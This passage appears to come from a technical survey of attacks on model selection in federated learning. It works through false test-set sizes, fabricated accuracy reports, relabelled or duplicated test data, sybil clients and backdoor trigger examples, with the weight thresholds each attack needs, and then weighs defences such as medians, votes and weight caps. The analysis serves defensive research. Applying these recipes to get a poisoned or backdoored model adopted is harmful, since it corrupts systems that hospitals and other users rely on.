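Shi and colleagues tested the attack against four defences: Multi-Krum; FABA, which discards updates far from the average; Zeno, which scores updates on a small test set at the server; and the median of each parameter. With six attackers, accuracy was about 52% under the median and Zeno, and clearly worse under Multi-Krum and FABA. With ten, Multi-Krum and FABA failed to converge and ended at about 20% accuracy, while the median and Zeno stayed about 10% below the level without attackers. In another comparison, with eight attackers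 and either Multi-Krum or FABA as the defence, the weight attack reduced accuracy by about 20%, compared with 2% to 5% for wrong labels or reversed updates.

False weights may not explain the whole loss, because replacing ten honest clients with attackers also cut the training data from 50,000 images to 26,000. Shi and colleagues compared the attack with training without attackers. A better comparison would keep the small clients but have them declare their true sizes.

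These experiments concern training weights, so applying them to test weights is an inference. A client can lie about either because the server can't check the size it reports, but the effect is probably different. A model trained on 100 images is poor, and giving it the weight of one trained on 2,500 makes the average worse. An accuracy measured on 100 test examples is only imprecise, with a standard error of 3 points at an accuracy of 0.90, compared with 0.6 points for 2,500 examples. A false test-set size therefore mostly adds noise if the client reports its accuracy truthfully. It biases the choice when the client also lies about accuracy, or when its data really do favour one candidate.

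Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested the second version, in which clients exaggerate, in *Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients*. They sampled ten of 100 clients in each round and had one client claim three times its real amount of data. If the ten clients were equally large, that would raise its share of the weight from 10% to 25%. On CIFAR-10, the final accuracy fell by 2.6% to 3.8%, depending on the training method. They also propose estimating a client's real amount of data from the gradients it computes in training. This check doesn't work for accuracy reports, because a validator computes no gradients.

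In one experiment in *Towards Federated Learning With Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting* (Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler, 2020), 100 clients shared the 60,000 training images of MNIST, and a single attacker claimed to have 10 million, which gave it more than 99% of the weight. Accuracy quickly collapsed under the ordinary mean, the median and the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. Many proofs of robustness assume a limit on the attackers' share of the weight, but Portnoy and colleagues point out that no such limit exists when clients report the size of their own datasets.

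In validation, an attacker may need only a few hundred extra examples to change which model is chosen. Those are much harder for a server to question than a hospital's claim to have 10 million test patients, which it would surely notice.

### What attackers want

Some attackers want the server to adopt a poisoned model. *An Overview of Federated Deep Learning Privacy Attacks and Defensive Strategies* (Enthoven and Al-Ars, 2020) gives the example of a phone keyboard that suggests a particular brand name. The attackers only have to make up the poisoned model's shortfall in ordinary accuracy, which is small if the backdoor is well made. If it is 0.2 points behind the clean candidate, attackers who report a false gap of ten points need just under 2% of the weight. A small share of the weight can therefore do serious harm in this case, even though the adopted model is almost as accurate as the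 best one.

Dishonest clients can report false scores that look plausible. *A Blockchain-based Decentralized Federated Learning Framework with Committee Consensus* (2020) describes a system in which a committee of clients scores each update by its accuracy on their own data. In the simulated attack, malicious committee members colluded and gave harmful updates random scores between 90% and 100%, similar to those of a good model.

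Other attackers want to stop the model from improving. Suppose the server accepts any model that scores at least 0.88. Attackers who report 0 need 0.02/0.90, or 2.2%, of the weight to block a model with an honest accuracy of 0.90. Attackers who report 1 need 0.02/0.14, or 14.3%, to get a model with an honest accuracy of 0.86 accepted. Blocking takes less weight because a false report can be 90 points below the good model's accuracy but only 14 points above the poor one's.

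If the server compares the new model with the current one instead, attackers can lie about both, and the original flip condition applies. Late in training, an update may improve accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, and attackers with about 0.1% of the weight can then block it.

Dishonest verifiers can promote bad updates and block good ones at the same time. In *FedBlock* (2024), verifiers score other clients' updates as 0, ½ or 1. Dishonest verifiers reversed their scores in one simulated attack and chose them at random in another. Results on CIFAR-10 got worse when 10% to 30% of the verifiers were dishonest and any client could be a verifier. Limiting the role to clients with a good record removed the effect.

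Random scores could also come from clients that want to avoid the work of testing. A lazy client that reports the same accuracy for every candidate can't change their order, because it adds the same amount to each score. It only narrows the gaps between scores, which makes it easier for other clients to change the chosen model.

A third kind of client means no harm but wants a model that suits its own data. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2024) analyses a simple case in which each client wants to estimate the mean of its own data and the server averages what the clients send. A client whose mean is far from the overall mean can reduce its own error by exaggerating. When there are many clients and all respond to this incentive, they exaggerate on average. *Faithful Edge Federated Learning* (2021) finds that clients with unusual data and large datasets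 have the least reason to join a federation. If they do join, they have a motive to skew the choice of model and a large share of the weight.

In the three-hospital example, Hospital 3 can change the chosen model by lying only about the size of its test set. Weighting by size selects A, which is ten percentage points less accurate than B for Hospital 3's patients. A leads by 150 correct answers in total at the other two hospitals, and each example that Hospital 3 declares reduces that lead by 0.1. If Hospital 3 declares 1,501 examples instead of 500 and reports both accuracies truthfully, the server will choose B.

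This kind of lie is especially hard to condemn or detect because B really is better for Hospital 3, and the server would have chosen B anyway under equal weighting.

### Why a malicious majority is a different problem

The attacks so far rely on the server averaging the reports, so it might resist them by combining the reports differently. Once half of the validators are malicious, no method of combining the reports can guarantee the right choice.

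Suppose ten validators have test sets of equal size. Five report 0.92 for model A and 0.85 for model B, and the other five report 0.84 for A and 0.91 for B. A is the right choice if only the first five are honest, and B is right if only the second five are. The server receives the same ten messages in both cases, so any rule that chooses one model from those messages must make the same choice both times and will be wrong in one of them.

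*Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (Liu, Gupta and Vaidya, 2021) proves this for any deterministic rule when at least half of the participants may be malicious. It covers a broader setting, in which each participant holds a cost function and the group tries to minimise the total. Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem either, because a rule that picks A with some probability does so with the same probability in both situations, and in one of them it will be wrong at least half of the time.

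If the malicious group grows to six of the ten clients, a rule that follows the larger group chooses the model they favor. A rule that followed the smaller group would fail whenever the larger group was honest.

Non-IID data makes the deception harder to detect. If all clients had similar data, the server could infer from two groups' opposite results that something was wrong, though not which group to believe. When hospitals differ in their patients and scanners, two honest groups could also get opposite results. The malicious group might have run the test correctly, but on altered data.

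With three or more candidates, attackers can also split their support so that several models look equally well backed. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) describes the general problem for mean estimation. If only a fraction γ of the data is genuine, attackers can arrange their share into about 1/γ clusters, any of which could be the true one. Similarly, if a fifth of the validators are honest, the malicious ones can split into four groups, each as large as the honest group and supporting a different model.

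An honest majority is not always enough for the server to identify the better model. In the three-hospital example, suppose the server knows that at most one hospital is lying. If Hospital 1 is lying, B is better for the other two hospitals' patients, but if Hospital 3 is lying, A is better. The server can't tell these cases apart.

Liu, Gupta and Vaidya give the general condition, from earlier work. If up to f of n participants are malicious, the group can find the exact answer only if any n − 2f honest participants would reach the same answer as a larger honest group of n − f that includes them. The honest participants must agree closely enough to compensate for the malicious ones. When half or more are malicious, n − 2f is zero or less, and the group cannot find the exact answer however closely the honest participants agree.

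The server also needs an honest majority among the clients that report, which an honest majority in the whole network does not guarantee. Andreina and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the clients chosen in each round are malicious. If the server draws ten validators at random from a large network, at least five will be malicious in about 15% of rounds when 30% of the network is malicious, and in about 3% of rounds when 20% is. If the server weights reports by the number of examples each client declares, a single client can gain a majority by declaring enough of them.

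### The price of a majority

In an open network, an attacker can also get a majority over any number of honest clients by creating enough fake ones, called sybils. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) demonstrates the effect in training with MNIST. One honest client held the images of the digit 1, and two sybils held images of 1 labeled as 7, so the sybils had twice as much influence on that digit as the honest client.

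Fake clients cost little to run. *MPAF* (2022) notes that an attacker can use free software to emulate many Android phones on one computer. Taking over real phones is harder because the attacker has to get past their security software.

Creating the accounts may be cheap too. A University of Cambridge analysis of the market for fake accounts found that, over the year to July 2025, verifying one by text message cost an average of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan. At the American price, verifying a thousand accounts would cost $260. These prices are for online platforms in general, and a federation that also checks the device would be more expensive to infiltrate.

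*Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) argues that research on attacks has split over how many clients an attacker controls. One group of studies assumes less than 1% of clients, all of them real devices the attacker has taken over, with well-protected systems such as Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's Siri in mind. The other assumes that more than 10% of clients are fake, which is realistic only for less secure systems, such as those built on third-party software.

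If all clients have equal weight, a dishonest 1% of those reporting can overturn an honest gap of up to one point between two models by scoring the better model 0 and the other 1. If they report a false gap of only ten points, they can overturn an honest gap of up to a tenth of a point. When 10% of the reporting clients are dishonest, these limits rise to 11 points and 1.1 points. An attacker can therefore still decide close contests in a protected system.

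Mozaffari and colleagues also propose combining the two approaches. The attacker takes over a few real clients, trains an image generator on their data and gives the generated images to many fake clients. They tested this only as an attack on training. In validation, these realistic images could help fake clients work out which accuracies would look normal.

### What can break the tie

If two groups of clients contradict each other and either could be honest, the server needs information from outside their reports, such as a small set of trusted test data. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) estimate that the number of verified examples needed to pick the right answer from m candidates grows as log(m), so ten candidates would need a little more than three times as many examples as two.

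The number of trusted examples the server needs depends on how often the candidates differ in correctness. If A and B differ on 6% of examples, the server needs about 570 for a two-point lead to be statistically significant. That is far fewer than the federation has, but many servers lack representative test data. These servers can keep several models instead of choosing one, as *LiD-FL* (Liu, Shan and colleagues, 2024) proposes.

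Knowing who the clients are also helps, because it can rule out one of the two situations. If ten reports come from ten separate licensed hospitals, the server's operator may have good reason to believe that most of them are honest. That belief isn't justified when anyone can register ten accounts.

Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, tested this idea in training. They split patient records among ten simulated hospitals that together trained a model to predict deaths in hospital. A trusted body, such as a licensing board, gave each real hospital a digital credential, and the system rejected updates from anyone without one. Without this check, three robust ways of combining the updates withstood a minority of sybils, but all three failed when half the participants were sybils trained on real records with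 reversed labels. With the check, the model performed as if there were no attack, even when sybils made up 60% of those trying to take part.

The credential check establishes only who sent an update, and it depends on an honest issuer whose signing key stays secret. On its own, it didn't stop hospitals with valid credentials that had reversed the labels in their own data.

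## How does a tampered test set differ from a false report?

A report is false when its numbers don't come from running the agreed test. With a tampered test set, the client runs the agreed code on the agreed model and reports the result accurately, but the accuracy figure is misleading because something is wrong with the labels, the inputs or the mix of examples. Repeating the test gives the same number, so it doesn't reveal the tampering. Proof that the client ran the right code doesn't reveal it either, because, as *CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2022) points out, a malicious client can give manipulated data to approved code.

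An honest client may also unknowingly test on data that someone else altered or that contains ordinary mistakes.

### Who corrupts the data

A client can tamper with its own test data, but an outsider can also tamper with it at the source. Pajola, Petrucci and colleagues note in *Model Selection Hijacking Adversarial Attack* (2026) that hundreds of projects reuse the same validation sets from open platforms such as Kaggle and Hugging Face. One poisoned set could therefore affect many projects, as well as any client in a federation that adds examples from it to its own test data.

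Most corruption is probably accidental. *FNBench* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists several reasons why clients' labels are wrong. Some clients take labels from keywords on a web page or from the predictions of an imperfect model. Others hire annotators who lack expertise, or take little care because they get little in return for taking part. The list concerns training data, but a client usually takes its test set from the same records.

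Even well-known public test sets contain many errors. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten datasets, and five crowd workers judged each flagged example that was checked. They estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, ranging from 0.15% in MNIST to 10% in QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. The estimate for ImageNet was about 6%, but it rose to nearly 20% when experts also reviewed images that the algorithm had not flagged.

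### Random label errors

Suppose a fraction h of the labels is wrong, there are K classes, and a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other K − 1 classes. A correct prediction still counts as correct if its label is intact, which has probability 1 − h. A wrong prediction counts as correct if the label happens to have changed to the class the model chose, which has probability h/(K − 1). A model with true accuracy a therefore has an expected measured accuracy of

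a′ = (1 − h) · a + (1 − a) · h/(K − 1)

Subtracting one model's measured accuracy from another's shows that the errors multiply the gap between them by

1 − hK/(K − 1)

*Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry, 2017) derives this factor in a proof about training. The factor applies even if the models' mistakes are spread unevenly across the classes, as long as the label errors are spread evenly.

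With ten classes and 30% of labels wrong, the factor is two thirds. Candidates with true accuracies of 90% and 88% then measure about 63.3% and 62.0%. Both scores fall sharply, but the better candidate stays ahead on average. The factor reaches zero only when 90% of the labels are wrong and contain no information about the true class. The lead shrinks more in a yes-or-no diagnosis, where the factor is 1 − 2h and the same 30% error rate reduces a two-point lead to 0.8 points.

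A smaller gap is easier for chance to reverse. Suppose A and B answer 1,000 test examples as follows:

| | Examples |
|---|---|
| Both right | 860 |
| Only A right | 40 |
| Only B right | 20 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 60 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 20 |

Model A is 90% accurate and model B is 88% accurate. If these proportions hold in general, B will score higher than A on about 0.5% of random samples of 1,000 correctly labelled examples. With 30% random label errors, that rises to about 2.4%, because the measured gap shrinks by a third while its standard error falls only from 0.77 to 0.67 points. The server would then need about 1.7 times as many examples to be as confident in its choice.

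A federation with noisy labels could collect more examples or check the ones it has. Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that, for two-class problems, collecting one label each for more examples is better than collecting several labels per example and taking a majority vote.

Random label errors at a single client are a weak way to change which model wins, because they only shrink the gap between the models' scores. They can do more harm when the server compares a score with a fixed threshold. If a hospital with 10% of the weight has random errors in 30% of its labels and everyone else's labels are correct, the score of a 90% accurate model falls to 87.3%, and a server that requires 88% would reject it.

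*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether noisy labels can be used to choose among checkpoints. The researchers trained models by eleven methods on PathMNIST, which has nine classes of tissue images from bowel-cancer slides. They picked the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on a noisy validation set, then measured its accuracy on clean test data. At a random error rate of 50%, the chosen checkpoint was between 0.2 and 6.1 points less accurate than the best one, depending on the training method. This was still far better than using the last few checkpoints. With ordinary training, the chosen checkpoint reached 93.0%, while the last few averaged 52.3% because the model had by then fitted the wrong labels.

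The method failed at an error rate of 90%. The chosen checkpoints were 2% to 12% accurate, no better than guessing among nine classes. The formula roughly predicts this, since its factor for nine classes reaches zero at an error rate of 89%. But the method also had no accurate checkpoints to choose from, because the models had trained on equally bad labels and even the best checkpoints were at most 25% accurate.

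### Errors that follow a pattern

People usually mislabel images by confusing classes that look alike, and models make the same mistake. In a second set of experiments, Ma and colleagues drew each wrong label from the classes that were plausible for that image according to a trained model's predictions. At an error rate of 50%, the chosen checkpoint was now up to 10.7 points worse than the best one, although the loss was almost zero for some training methods.

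Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) prove in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* that noisy validation data can be reliable even when errors follow a pattern. The proof requires that the chance of an error depend only on the true class, and that each class keep its correct label more often than it receives any one wrong label, a condition called diagonal dominance. *LiLAW* (2025) explains that diagonal dominance can hold even when more than half the labels in a class are wrong, if the errors are spread over many other classes. Under these conditions, a perfect model gets the highest expected accuracy on the noisy labels, and any model whose accuracy is close to that maximum is close to perfect.

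But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the better of two imperfect models will score higher. Suppose a hospital records 40% of its severe cases as moderate. Candidate A recognises 90% of severe cases and calls the rest mild, while B recognises 88% and calls the rest moderate. Scored against the hospital's labels, A gets 54% of the severe cases right and B gets 57.6%, because some of B's mistakes match the hospital's. The labels meet both of Chen and colleagues' conditions, yet the worse candidate scores higher on these cases, and testing more of them wouldn't change that.

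The same proof also bounds the sampling error. With 1,000 noisy examples, there is at most a 1% chance that the measured accuracy exceeds the model's expected accuracy on noisy labels by more than 4.8 points. That margin is wide compared with a gap of one or two points between candidates.

Northcutt and colleagues found this kind of bias in real data. Correcting the ImageNet labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 models. But on the mislabelled images alone, the large model NASNet ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the small model ResNet-18 went from last to first. Part of this reversal is expected, because a model that matches the wrong label on an image can't also match the right one. Northcutt and colleagues also suggest that larger models learn the annotators' systematic mistakes more closely. By their estimate, if mislabelled images made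 up about 9% of the test set instead of 2.9%, ResNet-18 would be more accurate than the larger ResNet-50, but ResNet-50 would still score higher on the original labels.

In a federation, averaging across clients would not easily remove these errors if they have a common cause, such as the same labelling software or diagnostic guideline, because each added client would have the same bias.

### Relabelling to favour one candidate

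A malicious client can favor B much more effectively than by adding random label errors, because the server sends it both candidates before the test. It can run them privately, look for examples on which they disagree, and change those labels to B's answers.

Changing labels can't push the measured gap between two candidates above δ, the fraction of inputs on which they give different answers. When they give the same answer, any label makes both right or both wrong and adds nothing to the gap.

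In the table, A and B disagree on 80 of the 1,000 examples, so δ is 8%. B is already right on 20 of them. If the client changes the other 60 labels to B's answers, A's accuracy becomes 86% and B's becomes 94%. A really leads by two points but now appears to trail by eight, and neither accuracy looks suspicious. Changing 11 labels to B's answers is enough to put B ahead on this client's data, if the client picks examples that only A gets right. If 300 labels were wrong at random instead, A would still lead on average.

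To change the server's choice, the attackers' weight share b must satisfy the same condition as for a plausible false report, with δ in place of the false gap:

b > D / (D + δ)

If model A's honest lead over model B is two points and the models disagree on 8% of examples, attackers who can change only test labels need a share of 0.02/0.10, or 20%, to cancel that lead. Attackers who report false scores of 0 for A and 1 for B need only about 2%. Changing labels is therefore a much weaker attack than lying about the scores.

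When candidates are more alike, the attacker has fewer useful labels to change, but the honest accuracy gap between the candidates is usually smaller too. For two checkpoints that disagree on 2% of inputs and differ in accuracy by 0.2 points, the threshold is about 9%.

The limit disappears if the client can also choose the inputs. It can keep only the 80 examples on which the candidates disagree and label them all with B's answers. The agreed code then returns exactly 0 for A and 1 for B. This makes tampering as strong as a false report, and the threshold falls back to about 2%. The only drawback for the client is that it has 80 examples to declare instead of 1,000, and it can make up the difference with copies.

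### Dropping and copying examples

A client can also change the outcome without mislabeling any examples. If it deletes the 40 examples that only A gets right, 960 remain. A is right on 860 of them and B on 880, so A's measured accuracy is 89.6% and B's is 91.7%. Checking every remaining example would reveal no errors.

Dropping examples that both candidates fail has little effect on their order, but it can help a poor model pass a threshold. A model that gets 860 of 1,000 examples right rises from 86% to 88% accuracy if the client removes 23 of the 140 it gets wrong. This can happen by accident. A hospital may exclude blurred scans from its test set because its staff can't label them with confidence, and the model may do worst on those scans.

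Copying examples works in the other direction and also increases the client's weight. In an earlier example, one client changed the server's choice by falsely declaring 201 examples and reporting accuracies of 0 for A and 1 for B. It could report the same numbers truthfully if its test set consisted of 201 copies of one genuine, correctly labelled photograph that only B classifies correctly. Copying examples that both candidates get right has a milder effect, raising both accuracies and narrowing the gap between them.

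A client can even copy every record the same number of times, which leaves the proportions of its data unchanged. In the earlier example of three hospitals, Hospital 3 favoured B but was too small to change the outcome. If it stored each of its 500 records four times, it would have 2,000 examples and B would win. A faulty database export could cause this. Northcutt and colleagues found duplicate images in Caltech-256, a public photo collection, and had not seen these duplicates reported before.

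Copies also make the score look more precise than it is. They add no information, but the usual formulas for the standard error treat each one as a new example. If every client stored each record four times, the calculated standard error would be half the true one. *FLShield* (2023), a system in which clients test models built from other clients' updates, discourages validators from using more than a set number of examples. This would limit the gain from copying, but *FLShield* acknowledges that validators might not comply.

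### Trigger examples

A backdoor creates inputs on which the candidate models disagree, so an attacker who wants the server to adopt a backdoored model doesn't have to search for them. The backdoored model predicts a class chosen by the attacker, the target class, whenever an input contains the trigger. Rieger and colleagues explain that the trigger can be a pattern of pixels, such as a small red rectangle, or a feature of the scene, such as the striped background behind the cars in Andreina and colleagues' experiment.

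Suppose a malicious client adds pictures of cars in front of stripes to its test set and labels them as birds. The backdoored model classifies them as birds and is marked correct, while the clean model classifies them as cars and is marked wrong. The more reliably the backdoor works, the higher the backdoored model scores on the test that should catch it.

If a fraction t of the client's examples contain the trigger, the backdoor works every time, and the clean model never predicts the target class on them, the poisoned model's lead on that client's data is

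t − (1 − t) · D

where D is the poisoned model's shortfall on ordinary examples. With 5% triggered examples and a shortfall of 0.2 points, the poisoned model leads by 4.8 points. Attackers then need about 4% of the weight to have it adopted. If they test on triggered examples alone, they need about 0.2%. Honest clients can't offset this with their own tests, because they rarely hold triggered pictures and see only the 0.2-point difference.

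Trigger examples also need less preparation than targeted relabelling. The attacker knows the trigger in advance, so it can plant the examples before any candidate exists. It could even publish them where honest clients collect data. A client that downloaded these pictures and split them between its training and test sets would help train the backdoor, then count the backdoor's predictions as correct during testing.

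### Overlap with the training data

If some of the test examples were also in the training data, the test partly measures memorisation. Suppose model A scores two points higher than model B on new examples, but B has memorised more and scores five points higher on training examples. B will then score higher overall if more than two sevenths of the test set, about 29%, comes from the training data.

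Label errors make overlap between training and test data more harmful. A large neural network can fit its training labels perfectly even when many are wrong, as Chen and colleagues discuss. If 30% of the labels are wrong, a network that has memorised them all scores 100% on those examples but is right about only about 70% of new ones. A model that always gave the true answer would score 70% on the same training examples. Testing on the training data would therefore rank the memorising network 30 points above the model that is always right.

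Training and test data sometimes overlap by design. *SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system in which each client's validation data are a random subset of its training data. Flaws in the training set, such as mislabelled or triggered pictures, are then likely to be in the test set too. Data can also overlap between clients. One hospital may train on a patient's scan while another tests on a copy of it, and neither can notice because they don't share their data.

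### What experiments have tested

The weight thresholds for tampering given above, from 20% for relabelling to 0.2% for trigger examples, were calculated rather than measured. There appear to be no published experiments in which validators in a federation alter their test data and the server then chooses a model by weighted accuracy.

Most studies of dishonest validators change the scores or votes directly. The committee and FedBlock experiments described earlier used random or reversed scores. *Defending Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning with Blockchain* (2023) likewise analyses malicious voting, and it describes its validation as difficult to attack because each client's validation set is private. Privacy makes it harder for outsiders to alter the data, but it doesn't stop the owner from altering it, and it prevents everyone else from checking it.

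Research on bad data mostly concerns training. Jiang and colleagues compared 18 methods on six datasets with synthetic, human and systematic label errors, but they studied how well models train on clients' faulty labels, not how well clients can test models with those labels.

Among studies of federated learning, Choi and colleagues come closest to testing tampered data. In SLVR, a group of computers uses secure multi-party computation to measure the accuracy of each client's update on other clients' data without revealing the models or the data. Clients can't lie about accuracies because they don't report them, but they can still supply bad data, which Choi and colleagues call a new attack surface. They suggest an attacker could flip labels to lower the scores of honest updates or embed backdoors to raise the scores of malicious ones.

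In their experiment, malicious clients set the scores directly instead of building such data, giving +1 to every malicious update and −1 to every honest one. Choi and colleagues prove that no tampered data could do more damage, so the result is a worst case. With 10% of 100 clients malicious, accuracy on CIFAR-10 ended at 73.3%, compared with 77% to 78% under three simpler attacks.

Choi and colleagues admit that an attacker may not find data that produces these scores. The score is the updated model's accuracy minus the previous global model's accuracy on the same data. No single test set can produce both +1 and −1, because the previous model would have to get every example wrong for the first and every example right for the second. On any one test set, a malicious update can therefore score at most 1 higher than an honest update, whereas the gap in the experiment was 2. Real tampering would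 probably do less damage than the experiment did, but nobody has measured how much less.

In one experiment, Rieger and colleagues assigned random labels to both the training and test sets, and their defence still succeeded every time. But their validators look for unusual activity inside the network instead of measuring accuracy, so we can infer little about weighted accuracy from this result.

The most direct evidence comes from outside federated learning. Pajola and colleagues tested an attack called MOSHI that changes only the validation set. The victim trains models with different settings and keeps the one with the lowest validation loss. The attacker decides which model the victim should pick, then trains a generator to produce examples that raise the other models' loss but barely affect that model's. The attacker then replaces some or all of the validation set with these examples.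 The attacker may want the victim to pick a model that does badly on new data, or one that is slower or uses more energy.

The results varied widely between tasks. When the attacker replaced the whole validation set and aimed for poor performance on new data, the chosen model was about 21 times worse than the properly chosen one on MNIST, by the attack's own measure. It was two to four times worse at recognising spoken commands and only 12% to 18% worse on CIFAR-10. The attack on speed led to the choice of an MNIST model that was 3.8 times slower. On the other two tasks, the chosen model was never slower, and in three of four cases it was faster. Replacing the whole validation set had no clear advantage over replacing part of it, although results on the speech task were erratic.

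On MNIST, the attack worked equally well whether the attacker had the candidate models themselves or knew only the range of designs the victim was considering. A validator in a federation is in the stronger of these positions because the server sends it the candidates, but it controls only its share of the test data. MOSHI also exploited model selection based on loss, which a single example can raise without limit. With weighted accuracy, each example counts only as right or wrong, so the same tampered data would probably do less harm.

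## Do votes, medians and weight caps protect the choice?

A dishonest client can shift a weighted accuracy by declaring a large test set or by reporting accuracies far from the honest ones. Weight caps limit what it gains by declaring a large test set. Trimmed means, medians and votes limit how far one report can move the result. These methods use only the reported numbers, so they cannot distinguish a false report from an accurate report on a tampered test set.

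### Limiting the weights

The simplest limit is to give every validator the same weight. A client then gains nothing by declaring more examples, but one malicious client in ten can still overturn a lead of up to 11 points.

Portnoy and colleagues propose a compromise that caps the declared sizes. The server chooses α, the largest fraction of clients it thinks may be malicious, and α\*, the largest share of the total weight it will let them hold. It then finds the highest cap at which the fraction α of clients with the largest declared sizes holds no more than α\* of the total weight.

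Suppose nine honest hospitals declare 4,000, 2,000, 1,000, 1,000, 500, 500, 500, 250 and 250 examples, and an attacker declares a million. Without a cap, the attacker has 99% of the weight. If the server limits any one of the ten clients to 25% of the weight, the cap is 3,000 examples. The capped sizes add up to 12,000, so the attacker has a quarter of the weight. The cap also reduces the largest honest hospital's count from 4,000 to 3,000. Portnoy and colleagues prove that no other way of lowering the sizes meets the limit with a smaller total change.

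Portnoy and colleagues tested the cap while training a model to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works, with α at 10% and α\* at 50%. Without an attack, capped weights did as well as full weights, while equal weights gave lower accuracy, especially with the median. When 10% of the clients were malicious and each claimed to have a million examples, training with uncapped weights collapsed. Capped weights kept training stable, but only when combined with a median or trimmed mean. With a plain average on MNIST, equal weights did better than capped weights in three of the four attacks. They explain that the cap lets attackers hold nearly half of the weight.

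A weighted median can tolerate a share of that size, because it fails only when attackers hold half of the weight. The same share is far too large for a weighted accuracy, where a two-point lead is safe only if attackers hold less than 2%. With ten validators, no cap can guarantee that limit if even one is an attacker, because equal weights already give each validator 10%. A cap therefore helps mainly when combined with a rule that also limits the effect of extreme reports.

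The declared size can also help expose a lie. *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* tolerates less deviation from clients with more data, because chance affects their results less. If other clients report about 90% accuracy, a report five points away is unremarkable if it comes from 100 examples but very suspicious if it comes from 10,000. This reasoning assumes that clients have similar data, since a large hospital with unusual patients would also look suspicious.

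### Trimmed means, medians and votes

To limit the effect of extreme reports, the server can subtract each validator's accuracy for B from its accuracy for A and combine the differences with a robust rule, such as the median. Applying the rule to each model's accuracies separately can mislead. Suppose three hospitals measure 95%, 80% and 70% for A and 94%, 79% and 85% for B. The median accuracy is 80% for A and 85% for B, even though A is ahead at two of the three hospitals. The median difference is one point in A's favour.

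The rule for combining validators' results can be a trimmed mean, a median or a vote. In a vote, each validator names the model that did better on its data, and the size of the difference doesn't matter.

Suppose eight honest validators with test sets of equal size find model A ahead of model B by 6, 5, 3, 2, 2, 1, −1 and −2 points, an average of 2. Malicious validators then join them and report scores of 0 for A and 1 for B.

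| Rule | Result with two attackers | Attackers needed for B to win |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | B ahead by 18.4 points | 1 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping two at each end | A ahead by 0.8 points | 3 |
| Median difference | A ahead by 1.5 points | 5 |
| One vote each | A wins 6–4 | 5 |

The trimmed mean fails once attackers outnumber the scores it drops at one end. The median and the vote fail at the same point as each other because, with an odd number of validators and no ties, the median difference favours A exactly when more than half of the validators do. The median also shows how large the lead is, which is useful if the server should replace its current model only for a clear improvement. A vote reveals less about each client and is easier to combine with secure aggregation, since the server needs only the totals. The protocol must still ensure that each hidden vote counts once.

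If a fraction p of the honest validators favours A, the vote chooses A as long as the malicious share b of all validators satisfies

b < (2p − 1) / (2p)

Attackers need half of the votes when all honest validators agree, a third when three quarters agree, and a sixth when 60% agree. Falsely reporting a plausible gap works as well as reporting an extreme one.

Small test sets weaken the vote because chance makes honest validators disagree. Suppose only model A is right on 4% of examples, only model B is right on 2%, and each validator has 100 examples. About 73% of honest validators will find A ahead, 15% will find B ahead and 12% will see a tie. If those with a tie abstain, attackers need on average about 37% of the validators to overturn A's two-point lead. Averaging accuracies instead of counting votes would lower that threshold to about 2%. The vote also protects less when the models are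 closer, and with figures of 1.1% and 0.9%, a gap of 0.2 points, its threshold falls to about 9%. Choosing the worse model in such a close contest usually lowers accuracy only slightly, but it can do more harm if the attackers' model contains a backdoor.

### When a large minority loses

Rules that ignore extreme reports also ignore honest clients with unusual results. Suppose ten honest hospitals of equal size test two models:

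| | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| Six hospitals | 91% | 90% |
| Four hospitals with older scanners | 80% | 90% |
| Average over all ten | 86.6% | 90.0% |

A wins the vote 6–4 and leads by one point on the median difference. B would be better for the average patient by 3.4 points, and for patients at four of the hospitals by ten. A trimmed mean favors B if it drops two values at each end, and A if it drops four.

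If the four hospitals had maliciously invented their results, A would be the right choice, but the server would receive the same reports either way. A rule that can withstand four malicious clients in ten must therefore be able to disregard four honest ones. Before acting on a narrow vote, the server can at least look at the reports and ask why four hospitals differ so sharply from the rest. Secure aggregation would prevent this check because it hides individual reports from the server.

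### Estimating the number of malicious clients

A trimmed mean needs an estimate of how many clients are malicious, and the server rarely has a good one. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, found that the error can be arbitrarily large if an aggregation rule is set to withstand fewer malicious clients than there are. With a trimmed mean, for example, some of the extreme values remain in the average.

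An estimate that is too high also has a cost. Chen and colleagues measure the error as the squared distance between the rule's result and the honest mean, divided by the variance among honest clients. For any rule that withstands f̂ malicious clients, the worst-case error is at least

f̂ / (n − f − f̂)

The paper also constructs a rule that comes within a constant factor of this limit, although the factor in its proof is 84. The paper is about combining model updates, but the limit applies equally to single numbers such as accuracy differences. The example of the ten hospitals reaches the limit exactly. When no clients are malicious and the rule can withstand four, the limit is 4/6. The rule must return the one-point lead on which six hospitals agree, which is 4.4 points away from the true average.

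Suppose two of 20 validators are malicious and the difference between A and B has a standard deviation of five points across the honest ones. If the server correctly allows for two malicious validators, the worst-case error is at least 1.8 points. If it allows for eight, the worst-case error is at least 4.5 points, enough to reverse a two-point lead. The median doesn't require an estimate of how many validators are malicious, but it has a similar drawback because it protects against almost half of the clients being malicious even when all of them are honest.

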